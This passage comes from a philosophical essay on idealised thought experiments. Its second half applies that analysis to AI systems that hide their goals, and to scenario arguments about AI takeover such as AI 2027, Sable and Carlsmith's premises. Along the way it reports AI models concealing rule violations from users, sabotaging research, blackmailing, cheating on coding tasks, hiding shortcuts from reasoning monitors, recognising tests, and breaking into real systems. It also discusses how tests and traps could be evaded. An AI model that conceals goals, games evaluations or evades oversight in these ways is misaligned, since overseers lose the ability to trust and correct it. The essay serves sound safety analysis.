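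A limit system can also exist but behave differently from the finite systems. A finite row of weights joined by springs stays at rest until something disturbs it. Norton shows that in classical mechanics an infinite row could start moving with no cause. Each weight would get its motion from the next one along, and since the row has no end, there is no last weight whose motion would remain unexplained. Physicists who work with infinite systems add conditions to exclude this, correcting the infinite system to match the finite ones. Norton thinks the finite systems should take priority.

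### The rotor that does not turn

Norton also has a thought experiment in which a limit goes wrong. A helicopter rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v, which gives it a lift of L = mv. Doubling the rotor's radius makes it sweep four times the area, so at the same rate of turning it moves 4m of air per second at speed v. Now halve the rate of turning. This halves both the speed of the air and the mass moved per second, so the lift is

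2m × v/2 = mv = L.

We can double the radius and halve the rate of turning as often as we like. After ten rounds, the rotor is 1,024 times as wide, turns 1,024 times more slowly and produces the same lift. After infinitely many rounds, it seems, we would have an infinite rotor that does not turn but still produces a lift of L. It would also need no power, because each round halves the power required.

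The anti thought experiment starts with a rotor at rest, which has no lift. Doubling its size doesn't change that, so an infinite rotor at rest has no lift either.

Norton finds the mistake in the assumption that infinitely many doublings of the moving rotor would produce a physically possible system. Lift requires a current of air, and a rotor at rest does not move any. We can also see why the two arguments disagree. If we multiply the radius by r and the rate of turning by s, the lift becomes

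(r × s)² × L.

In the first argument, r × s is always 1, and in the second it is always 0. If we kept it at 2, the rotor would again grow without end and slow toward a stop, but its lift would always be 4L. We can get any lift we like by choosing how quickly the rotor slows as it grows, so describing a rotor as "almost infinite" and "almost at rest" does not determine its lift.

### A test for perfect cases

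A perfect case is a good guide to imperfect ones if the property of interest approaches its value in the perfect case as cases get closer to perfect. The rotor shows that this must hold however we approach perfection, or at least along the route that real cases follow. It can also hold for one property but not another. For a falling body, it holds for the speed after two seconds but not for the top speed.

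Szilard's massless partition fails this test, since by Norton's calculation lighter partitions move about faster instead of settling down. Newton's spheres are harder to judge because Mach would expect the tension in the cord to fade if we gradually removed all the surrounding matter, and we cannot remove the stars to check.

Norton argues that an idealisation that comes from taking a limit is at best dispensable, because we can learn everything it would show about the real system from the approximation. He is right about what justifies the result, but somebody may still find the result by considering the perfect case. Stevin got his rule from the frictionless loop alone, whereas we can work out the effects of friction on two blocks by adding up forces.

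### Ideal limits and separate causes

Some philosophers give the perfect case a larger role. In a chapter of Horowitz and Massey's proceedings, Ronald Laymon discusses thought experiments as *ideal limits*. Norton takes this to mean that they get their force from being the limit of experiments that people have done or could do. On that reading, Stevin's chain would get its force from real chains on smoother and smoother slopes.

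Norton replies that many thought experiments are not limiting cases. He imagines a device, large enough to hold a banquet, that reverses the order of events inside it. Diners would bring up their food, chew it back into morsels and return it to their plates with their forks. The laws of physics allow this, but we never see it, so the world we observe has a direction in time that the laws lack. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require removing disturbances bit by bit, and the more realistic the banquet, the better the example works. Norton and Brown agree that a thought experiment need not idealise.

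Norton asks why imagining a limit, where one exists, should teach us anything unless we infer the result from the properties we assume the limit has. He adds that Laymon seems to agree, since Laymon also analyses thought experiments as unspoken arguments. Laymon's idea still helps explain where some of the premises come from, because a trend in real experiments can be good evidence of what happens at the limit.

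Ernan McMullin defended idealisation in science more generally in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). According to the *Galilean Idealization Handout* (2026), he advised studying each cause in a complicated situation separately and then combining them. An experimenter can isolate a cause by building better apparatus, and a thought experimenter can by imagining that the other causes are absent.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, explain that McMullin was answering Nancy Cartwright's view that explanation in science has little to do with truth. McMullin replied that scientists can gradually put back the complications a model leaves out. If the model then improves, they have reason to think the original was right about something. One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the nucleus never moves and the electron obeys Newtonian mechanics.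 When Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, the new model predicted the observed *fine structure* of hydrogen's spectrum, in which apparently single lines turn out to be several lines close together. For slow electrons, it gave the same results as Bohr's model.

McMullin's method works well when we know how the causes combine, as we do with forces, which add together. It works less well for two medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Successful additions can also make a model seem better than it is. For example, physicists later abandoned Bohr's and Sommerfeld's orbits for quantum mechanics, in which electrons do not have definite orbits.

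### Do we have to believe in phenomena?

McAllister (1996), in *The Evidential Significance of Thought Experiment in Science*, asks why anyone should accept a perfect case as evidence. He thinks the answer lies in a doctrine Galileo brought to mechanics, which holds that every real event results from a few stable, universal *phenomena* and many *accidents*, such as the shape of a stone or a gust of wind. Galileo wanted mechanics to describe only the phenomena, while Aristotle's followers wanted it to explain real events, including their accidents.

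McAllister (2004), in *Thought Experiments and the Belief in Phenomena*, describes thought experiments as an outgrowth of laboratory work. To reduce the influence of accidents, Galileo polished his bronze balls and smoothed the parchment in the groove they rolled down. But physical refinements were not always enough. He wanted to show that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the mast's foot, but on a rolling deck it would land somewhere different each time. McAllister suggests that in such cases Galileo continued removing accidents in thought until no physical apparatus was left.

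Aristotelians mostly replied with reports of real events, such as heavy bodies landing before light ones and stones falling from the mast into the sea. McAllister considers this a legitimate position and concludes that thought experiments are "evidentially inert" for anyone who rejects Galileo's doctrine. He finds a similar division among historians today. Some military historians look for regularities in how people behave, so they ask what a general would have done with better information. Art historians seldom ask such questions, because most of them treat events as unique.

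Norton objects that Aristotle himself used thought experiments. Aristotle imagined the Earth forming as matter moved towards a centre from all sides, and concluded that it would be a sphere. He then imagined adding a weight many times the Earth's to one half of it, and worked out how everything would move. The botanist Carl Linnaeus argued that differences in soil had not produced the variety of plant species, because if they had, plants moved back to their original place would return to their original form. According to Norton, a science can use thought experiments as long as it allows reasoning about hypothetical cases, and any science that looks for laws or dependable regularities does.

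McAllister answers that most of Aristotle's examples are reasoning from hypothesis and analogy, and belong to his project of organising knowledge rather than his study of nature. This will not trouble Norton, who thinks a thought experiment is reasoning from a hypothesis.

McAllister is more convincing when he says that Galileo's conclusion about falling bodies holds only in a world unlike ours, where speed depends on weight alone. The Aristotelians could reasonably ask what such a world has to do with real stones. But Galileo could offer them more than a doctrine, because his comparison of gold and copper in thinner and thinner media concerned real falls. Evidence can therefore help to show whether something stable remains when we take the accidents away. The answer may be yes for falling bodies and no for the history of art.

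In 1996, McAllister went further and held that the practitioners of a science *stipulate* what counts as evidence in it. He notes that his opponents would say astrologers wrongly treat the positions of planets as evidence about human affairs. On his own account, astrologers could not be wrong about this, because their stipulation settles it. That seems unacceptable, since we cannot make planets informative by stipulation any more than we can make a real slope smooth.

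### Close to something more realistic

*De-idealisation* means checking an idealised case by making it more realistic. Some philosophers think its goal is a complete description of the real system, but others object that scientists never have one. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan point out that scientists often begin with a simple model and add to it, so they have no full description to go back to. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists put little effort into removing or controlling their idealisations.

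Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a complete description of anything. They conclude that the standard for checking idealisations was too high, but that idealisations still need checking. They ask only that an idealised model be close enough, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

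Sometimes scientists can turn an idealisation down gradually. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n units of gas, with R a constant. It treats the molecules as taking up no room and exerting no forces on each other. Van der Waals's equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

corrects for the forces with a and for the molecules' size with b. If both are zero, we get the ideal gas law back, and if the corrections are small, as they are at low pressure and high temperature, we can safely use it. Van der Waals still treated molecules as featureless hard balls, but his equation is realistic enough for this check.

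At other times, an idealization can't be relaxed gradually. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained *singularities*, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the singularities resulted from the symmetry, but Einstein's equations are too complicated to solve again with the symmetry slightly relaxed. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead proved, without assuming the symmetry, that some paths through spacetime must end. A path that ends is not quite the same as infinite curvature, but Luo and Chua think the two ideas are close enough for the proof to support the early models. They also accept comparison with measurements as a way to support an idealized model. Bohr's model, for instance, gained credibility because its predicted value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, was close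 to the measured value.

Luo and Chua write about models in physics, but a thought experimenter drawing conclusions about the real world could meet the same standard. She would need to say which property her conclusion concerns, describe a less perfect version of her scenario, and show that the conclusion still roughly holds there. She would also need some reason to think that this version is more like the real thing. The rough slopes meet all these requirements in Stevin's case. If she could not relax her stipulation gradually, as might happen with perfect concealment, she could look for a different scenario that leads to the same conclusion without it. Gettier would not need to do any of this, because his story only had to be possible.

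She would have to compare the realistic case with the perfect case itself, not just with the cases next to it. Every rotor in Norton's series has exactly the same lift as the one before it, so comparing each with the next would never show that the lift disappears at the last step, when the rotor is at rest.

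## An AI system stipulated to hide its goals perfectly

Perfect concealment is an extreme version of an older idea, in which an AI system hides its goals only for as long as it needs to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined developers testing an AI in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can do no harm. In their experience smarter systems have been safer, and this one behaves so well that they let it out. But it cooperated only because it was weak, and once it is too strong to stop, it turns on them without warning. Bostrom called this a *treacherous turn*. The LessWrong forum page *Treacherous Turn* suggests why behaviour might change so abruptly. A weak agent does best by trading with people and seeming friendly, because they can shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it can take what it wants.

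In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked how training could produce such a system. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on an objective the developers chose, but the model may end up pursuing a different one. If the model can also predict that scoring poorly will lead training to change its objective, it has a reason to score well, whatever its own objective is. Hubinger and colleagues called this *deceptive alignment*.

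In one example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three runs. So it can reach B more often by going to A until training ends.

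Hubinger and colleagues stipulated the agent's goal, what the agent knows and when the modifications stop, and worked out from these that the agent would benefit from hiding its goal. That makes their conditional conclusion more informative than one that stipulates the concealment. But the agent's task is very easy, because the only test is to watch which corner it goes to. The example shows why a system might have a reason to hide its goals, but not that it could hide them from determined testers.

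They also proposed three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, or the system has nothing to protect. The system must be able to model the objective that training selects for, or it has no reason to give up B now. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, or it gains nothing by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues add that whether these conditions are possible is a separate question from whether they are likely.

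### Perfect against which tests?

To say that a system hides its goals perfectly, we have to specify the tests, the period and the observers. For every test in the chosen class, and every result it could have, perfect concealment requires that

P(result given hidden goals) = P(result given no hidden goals).

That no test in the class reveals hidden goals therefore only restates the stipulation, and tests outside the class might still reveal them.

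The equation can hold even if the system isn't hiding anything on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can. No test of behaviour in that environment can distinguish them, though neither is deceiving anyone. Unplugging the lamp would be a test outside the class. The system whose goal is to press the button would keep pressing it, but the other would have no reason to once it learned that the lamp no longer worked.

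The choice of observers matters because a system may hide something from one person and not from another. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post about an agent built on Google's Gemini 3, describes a case in which the model broke an explicit rule and kept this out of its answer to the user. But anyone who read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, could have learned of the violation, which the model discussed there along with how to conceal it.

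A system's disclosures can also depend on who it has been told will read them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The researchers replayed parts of one incident and asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

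The period over which the equation holds matters most. If it held for every observation anyone could ever make, hidden goals would not make theft, sabotage or a seizure of power more likely, because people can observe all of these. The system would then be as safe as one with no hidden goals, unless the harm left nobody to notice it. With that exception, someone who stipulates unlimited concealment to show how dangerous such a system would be has ruled out the danger.

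A treacherous turn therefore needs concealment that lasts through testing and then ends, as the grid agent's does after two runs. The tests must also leave out whatever eventually makes the system act differently. If testers could simulate the system's later opportunities so well that it could not tell them from real ones, it might reveal its goals early.

### What a passed test is worth

A developer's tests will probably catch a system that hides its goals some of the time, rather than never. The two calculations below are this report's own and compare these cases.

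Suppose that before any testing, the probability that a system has hidden goals is 0.1 (an illustrative figure), and that systems without hidden goals always pass. If concealment is perfect, systems with hidden goals always pass too. Passing is therefore no evidence either way, and the probability of hidden goals stays at 0.1.

Now suppose the tests catch 90% of the systems with hidden goals. The probability that a system has hidden goals and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that it has none and passes is 0.9. The probability of hidden goals after a pass is therefore

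0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

The same calculation works for other rates of detection:

| Share of systems with hidden goals that the tests catch | Probability of hidden goals after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.099 |
| 50% | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.011 |
| 99% | 0.001 |

The probability changes smoothly as the detection rate falls to zero, so perfect concealment is a good guide to nearly perfect concealment by the test for perfect cases. A developer whose tests catch 1% of concealers learns almost as little from a pass as one whose tests catch none.

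If the tests catch no system that hides its goals, people who began with different probabilities will also keep them. Someone who started at 0.5 will still be at 0.5 after the system passes, and someone who started at 0.001 will still be at 0.001. They would need other evidence to settle their disagreement.

Passing an evaluation can become weaker evidence even if no system is trying to hide its goals. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised this worry about how Anthropic described testing its Claude 4 models. The company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist suspects that developers who work this way continue until the model passes enough of the evaluations and then release it. If so, any model they release will pass, whether training removed a fault or only the signs of it that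 the evaluations measure. Developers could learn more from tests they didn't use in training.

### Many small chances of detection

Developers can also run more than one test. Suppose each test has only a 0.001 chance of exposing a system with hidden goals, and that the tests are independent, so that one test's failure to expose the system does not make the next more likely to fail. The chance that all n tests miss it is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

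1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 0.63 for 1,000 tests and 0.99 for 5,000. If we start again from a 0.1 probability that a system has hidden goals, passing all 5,000 tests lowers that probability to about 0.0007. But if the chance of detection is exactly zero, no number of tests will expose the system, and the probability stays at 0.1.

Perfect concealment is therefore a poor guide to nearly perfect concealment when the number of tests is unlimited. As with Norton's rotor, the result depends on how we approach the limit. If we make each test ten times less likely to succeed but run ten times as many, the overall chance of detection stays at about 0.63, however weak each test becomes. Someone who argues that a very capable system would be "almost perfect" at hiding its goals has to say how many tests it would face.

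A failed test counts as detecting hidden goals only because we assumed that systems without them never fail. If those systems also failed one test in a thousand by accident, a failure would be equally likely with or without hidden goals. The equation for perfect concealment would then hold, even though the system with hidden goals sometimes failed.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the system can recognise every test of this kind, in which case none will expose it. Otherwise, each test has the same 0.001 chance of exposing it as before. After 5,000 tests, the chance of detection is then about 0.7 instead of 0.99, and more tests of the same kind can never raise it above 0.7. Even if the system passed an unlimited number of them, the probability of hidden goals would still be about 0.03. In the extreme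 case, where the tests all succeed or fail together, 5,000 of them provide no more evidence than one.

Real testers run into this problem. Anthropic's researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and noted that asking again about the same actions would add little precision, because the answers were highly correlated. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute has warned that related models may share blind spots, so a model may be a poor judge of another from the same family. In the institute's simulation, one OpenAI model missed about a fifth of another's violations when it saw only a record of the other's actions, and about half when it also saw the other's full written reasoning. Testers would usually do better to add a test that fails for different reasons than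 to repeat an existing one.

### What Norton and Brown could say about it

Neither Norton nor Brown developed his account for AI systems, so the application here is this report's own. On Norton's view, we should write out the argument and see what supports each line. The best argument from perfect concealment seems to be:

1. Each result of the developers' tests is equally likely whether or not a system has hidden goals.
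2. The developers know this and have no other evidence about the system's goals.
3. So after testing, they should be exactly as unsure about its goals as they were before.

This is a good argument, and a useful caution against treating clean results as proof of safety. It does not require the system to have hidden goals, since the developers of a perfectly honest system could not show that it was honest either.

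But the conclusion depends on the first line, which is stipulated. To apply it to a real system, we would need evidence about how often the tests in use miss hidden goals. Developers who don't know the detection rate need not act as if it were zero. If they think it is equally likely to be 0% or 90%, a passed test lowers the probability of hidden goals from 0.1 to about 0.058.

One way to find out more is to build a system with a known fault and see whether the tests reveal it. Anthropic did something like this in a simulated security exercise. None of its released models carried out the attack the exercise was designed to elicit, but a variant trained in a way that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. The exercise can therefore distinguish at least one badly trained model from the released ones. However, Anthropic had not trained the variant to hide anything, so the result is little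 evidence of how well the exercise would detect a system that was trying to look harmless.

On Brown's account, a thinker could gain a priori knowledge from the scenario only by seeing a law that links capability to concealment, perhaps that any sufficiently capable system with hidden goals can conceal them from its developers. Someone who stipulates the concealment has not seen such a law, because she has supplied the result herself.

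A defender of Brown could start from the agent on the grid instead, since nobody stipulates where it goes. Readers may feel they can see that any agent in its position would wait. But we get this result by comparing three visits to B with one, so we don't need to perceive a law. Even if there were such a law, it would be about what an agent has reason to do, not what its testers would fail to notice.

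Suppose instead that as systems become more capable, developers use them to build better tests, so that every improvement in hiding comes with a larger improvement in detection. This counter thought experiment seems no harder to imagine than a system that outwits its testers. Our sense that a clever enough agent could hide anything probably comes from our experience of clever people, but the deceptions we know about are the ones somebody discovered.

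### Evidence about real systems

Likewise, if an AI system had concealed something perfectly, nobody would have a record of it. Known cases can therefore show that models sometimes conceal things, and how well, but not that perfect concealment never happens. The lack of evidence doesn't support perfect concealment either, because we would also find no evidence if there were nothing to hide.

Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had attempted concealment, tried to evade oversight, or pursued goals other than their assigned tasks. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, and they took reckless and harmful actions in pursuit of those tasks. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none of similar severity.

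Yet Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. None of those tests was a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Developers can therefore miss a serious fault because they never tested for it, so a surprise after release does not show that a system had been hiding something.

It is less clear whether Claude Mythos 5 was frank about its beliefs. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first took this at face value. But when researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and found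 no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone. So a model can mislead observers without deliberately concealing anything.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other tests in which models secretly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. The researchers found these cases by reading transcripts, so the concealment was far from perfect.

Training can also make a model less open. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model came to mention its shortcuts less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's full safety report showing that the model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% by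 the end. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed a growing share of the shortcuts, but signs of them had become more common in the model's solutions, so a different test could still find them.

Models seem to vary widely in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, researchers from OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words. Even the best succeeded less than a sixth of the time. Those models are now old, and Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's report as showing that its newer model can often hide things from someone monitoring its reasoning,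 but does worse on hard tasks when it hides them. Google also could not rule out that, without additional safeguards, the model was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness that might let it undermine human oversight. This finding concerns the model's possible abilities and leaves open whether it has hidden goals.

To hide its goals during testing and act on them afterward, a system would also need some way to tell tests from real use. Exame reports that OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for signs that they suspected they were being tested. The models expressed this suspicion in more than half of attempts in one evaluation, and less than a quarter of the time in real coding work. So they can tell the difference to some extent, though they sometimes suspect a test when there is none. A system that waited until it was sure would miss some opportunities to act on its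 goals, and one that acted on a guess would sometimes reveal itself during a test.

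## Scenario arguments about advanced AI

Perfect concealment is a single stipulation, but the best-known scenarios about advanced AI cover years of imagined history, and their authors mix stipulations with measurements, extrapolated trends and guesses. To judge such a scenario, we need to know what its author is trying to show and where each step comes from.

### Possibilities, failures and forecasts

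Some authors only want to show that an outcome is *possible*. The agent on the three-by-three grid is a counterexample to the claim that an AI system that behaves well throughout training must have the goals its developers intended, much as Gettier's case of Smith was a counterexample to a theory of knowledge. One coherent case is enough to refute such a claim, however unlikely the case. An author who means that the outcome could happen in the real world also needs some evidence that each step could occur.

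A scenario can also show that a safeguard would fail under stated conditions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025) describes developers who set traps for a model called Agent-4 to catch it misbehaving when it thinks nobody is watching. The traps are shorter and simpler than its everyday work, so it recognises them and behaves well. We learn something here because we have to infer the failure from how the traps differ from real work, whereas a premise of perfect concealment already contains the failure. A developer can then check whether her own traps are too simple and whether her models can tell them from real work, without knowing how likely anyone is to build Agent-4. Similarly, an engineer can work out that a bridge would collapse in a certain wind without predicting the weather.

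A *forecast* also needs estimates of how likely each step is given the steps before it, and how likely the outcome is by other routes. A good forecasting record helps too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. That is some evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well, though it is a single scenario, and the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, is one of his co-authors.

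A reader who has found every step of a story possible can easily come away thinking that the whole story is likely.

### *AI 2027* as an argument

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped it and started again many times. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it rigorously researched science fiction.

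The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up AI research, so each model helps build the next. In autumn 2027 its researchers find signs that one of the models, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 an AI descended from it kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to models whose reasoning people can follow, and people stay in control.

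Written out as an argument, the race ending is roughly this:

| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length of coding task that AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. | Measured, by the AI evaluator METR |
| 2 | The trend keeps speeding up, and by March 2027 AI can do all the coding of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply. | Argued, by extrapolation |
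| 3 | These systems speed up AI research so much that by December 2027 AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. | Argued, from estimates |
| 4 | The AI acquires goals of its own and is willing to scheme for them. | Argued in general, stipulated in detail |
| 5 | The evidence against it is only circumstantial, and the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. | Stipulated |
| 6 | The AI builds a successor that serves it, and the successor wins people's trust and takes control. | Argued in general, stipulated in detail |
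| 7 | So almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030. | Conclusion |

The vote is a stipulation, because in the slowdown ending the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible to them, but they give no probability for either vote.

They acknowledge that the other steps are uncertain. They think the progress in step 3 could be up to five times slower or faster. For step 4, they note that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, so they pick one hypothesis to keep the story concrete. They also think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. In step 6, they guess at the strategy of something cleverer than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

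Norton's test for irrelevant particulars is to change a detail and see whether the conclusion survives. In AI 2027, OpenBrain works for the Defense Department under a particular kind of contract, which is included only to be specific. Another contract would do just as well. The scenario's outcome depends more on the assumption that Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 says that if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest English at that point, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

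Even the measured step has critics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued in January 2026 that METR's tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them about real work, and that the people it timed were a small and biased sample. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, object that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to handle before it can replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up the programmers' work.

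According to a footnote in the web version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the scenario's dates are roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely outcome, and their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability. If 2027 has a probability of 0.2 and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 0.8 probability that the predicted outcome happens in another year or never.

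### The argument behind Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The thesis, which segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, quotes in full, is a conditional. If anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their case for it is roughly:

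1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. (Stipulated)
2. These methods do not let developers choose what an AI will want, so it will almost certainly want things that conflict with human survival. (Argued)
3. A superintelligence that wanted such things would kill everyone in pursuing them, and nobody could stop it. (Argued)
4. Developers can test their solutions only on weaker systems, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. (Argued)
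5. So everyone dies. (Conclusion, given the first line)

None of these lines is a measurement. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite observations in support of the second, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in tests and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, but it takes an argument to infer from these what a superintelligence would want. They argue in part that most possible goals that would make an AI act friendly would have bad results if it pursued them with great power. segyges distrusts arguments that count possibilities this way. A phone's autocorrect also has a vast number of words to choose from, but it does much better than chance because it does not choose at random.

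The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story set in the near future. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model called Sable, which escapes the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases a plague. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that events will go this way. They say you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they consider the loss of control easy to predict.

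The Sable story therefore shows at most that one route is possible. The authors' confidence that *some* route would succeed has to come from the numbered argument, so a reader who finds the plague far-fetched has not refuted them. Even a reader who finds it convincing learns little about the argument's second line, because the story stipulates what Sable wants.

The conclusion is conditional, so it gives the probability of extinction only when combined with the probability that someone builds such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to keep the second probability low, and they call for international agreement to prevent anyone from building one. The conditional supports that call without predicting extinction, just as parents can warn a child that she will be burned if she touches the stove without predicting that she will touch it.

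### The cost of detail

Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 0.8 probability given the ones before it. The probability that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. If it has twenty steps with a probability of 0.95 each, the whole story has a probability of about 0.36. Adding a step can never make the whole more probable, but it often makes it more believable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the invasion was an extra condition.

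The usual reply is that many routes may lead to the same outcome. If there are three independent routes and each has a 0.33 probability, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70.

An outcome can be likely even if one story about it is unlikely, because it could come about in other ways. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but the AI could also take over without the theft.

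But routes often share steps. Suppose all three begin with the same 0.8 step, perhaps that somebody builds a powerful enough system, and go their separate ways afterwards. The remaining four steps of each route have a probability of about 0.41, so the total is

0.8 × (1 − 0.59³) ≈ 0.64.

The total could never exceed 0.8, however many routes we added. If the routes shared four steps and differed only in the last, the total would be about 0.41. Someone who says there are countless ways for an AI to take over may be right about the last step, but every one of those ways may still depend on the AI wanting to take over.

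### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk by dividing the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070, rather than by telling a story. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation. | 0.65 |
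| There are strong incentives to build them. | 0.80 |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 0.40 |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage. | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 0.40 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 0.95 |

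Multiplying these gives about 0.05. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 0.1.

Carlsmith's premises do not specify which company builds the system, in what year, or how it gains power. The race ending and the story of Sable are both ways for all six premises to come true, or nearly so, and each detailed story must be less probable than the general outcome it illustrates. Carlsmith's method also shows where people disagree. Doubling both of the 0.40 probabilities would quadruple the result to about 0.21. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled. Two of them, how hard it is to align an AI and whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, match Carlsmith's premises. The third is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

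The probabilities are still Carlsmith's judgments, and writing 0.40 beside a premise does not make it a measurement.

Yudkowsky thinks that dividing an argument into stages tends to make the estimated probability of its conclusion too low, and calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 1, and leave out other routes to the conclusion. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of about 0.5, which put Trump's chance at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Reluctance alone can have a large effect. If six stages each deserve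 0.98, their combined probability is 0.89, but someone who never goes above 0.9 will get at most 0.53.

Soares made a related objection to Carlsmith's report, that a single chain of premises suits disasters poorly because there are many ways for things to go wrong. This seems right as a warning about how people use the method, but the method can also make disaster look too likely. If someone lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a probability of 0.8, the probability of disaster is 0.67. If the list is instead of five things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen, the same probabilities give 0.33. A forecaster can check herself by estimating the chances of disaster and of survival separately. If they do not add up to 1, she has left out some routes or misjudged some stages.

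### Mistaking stories for evidence

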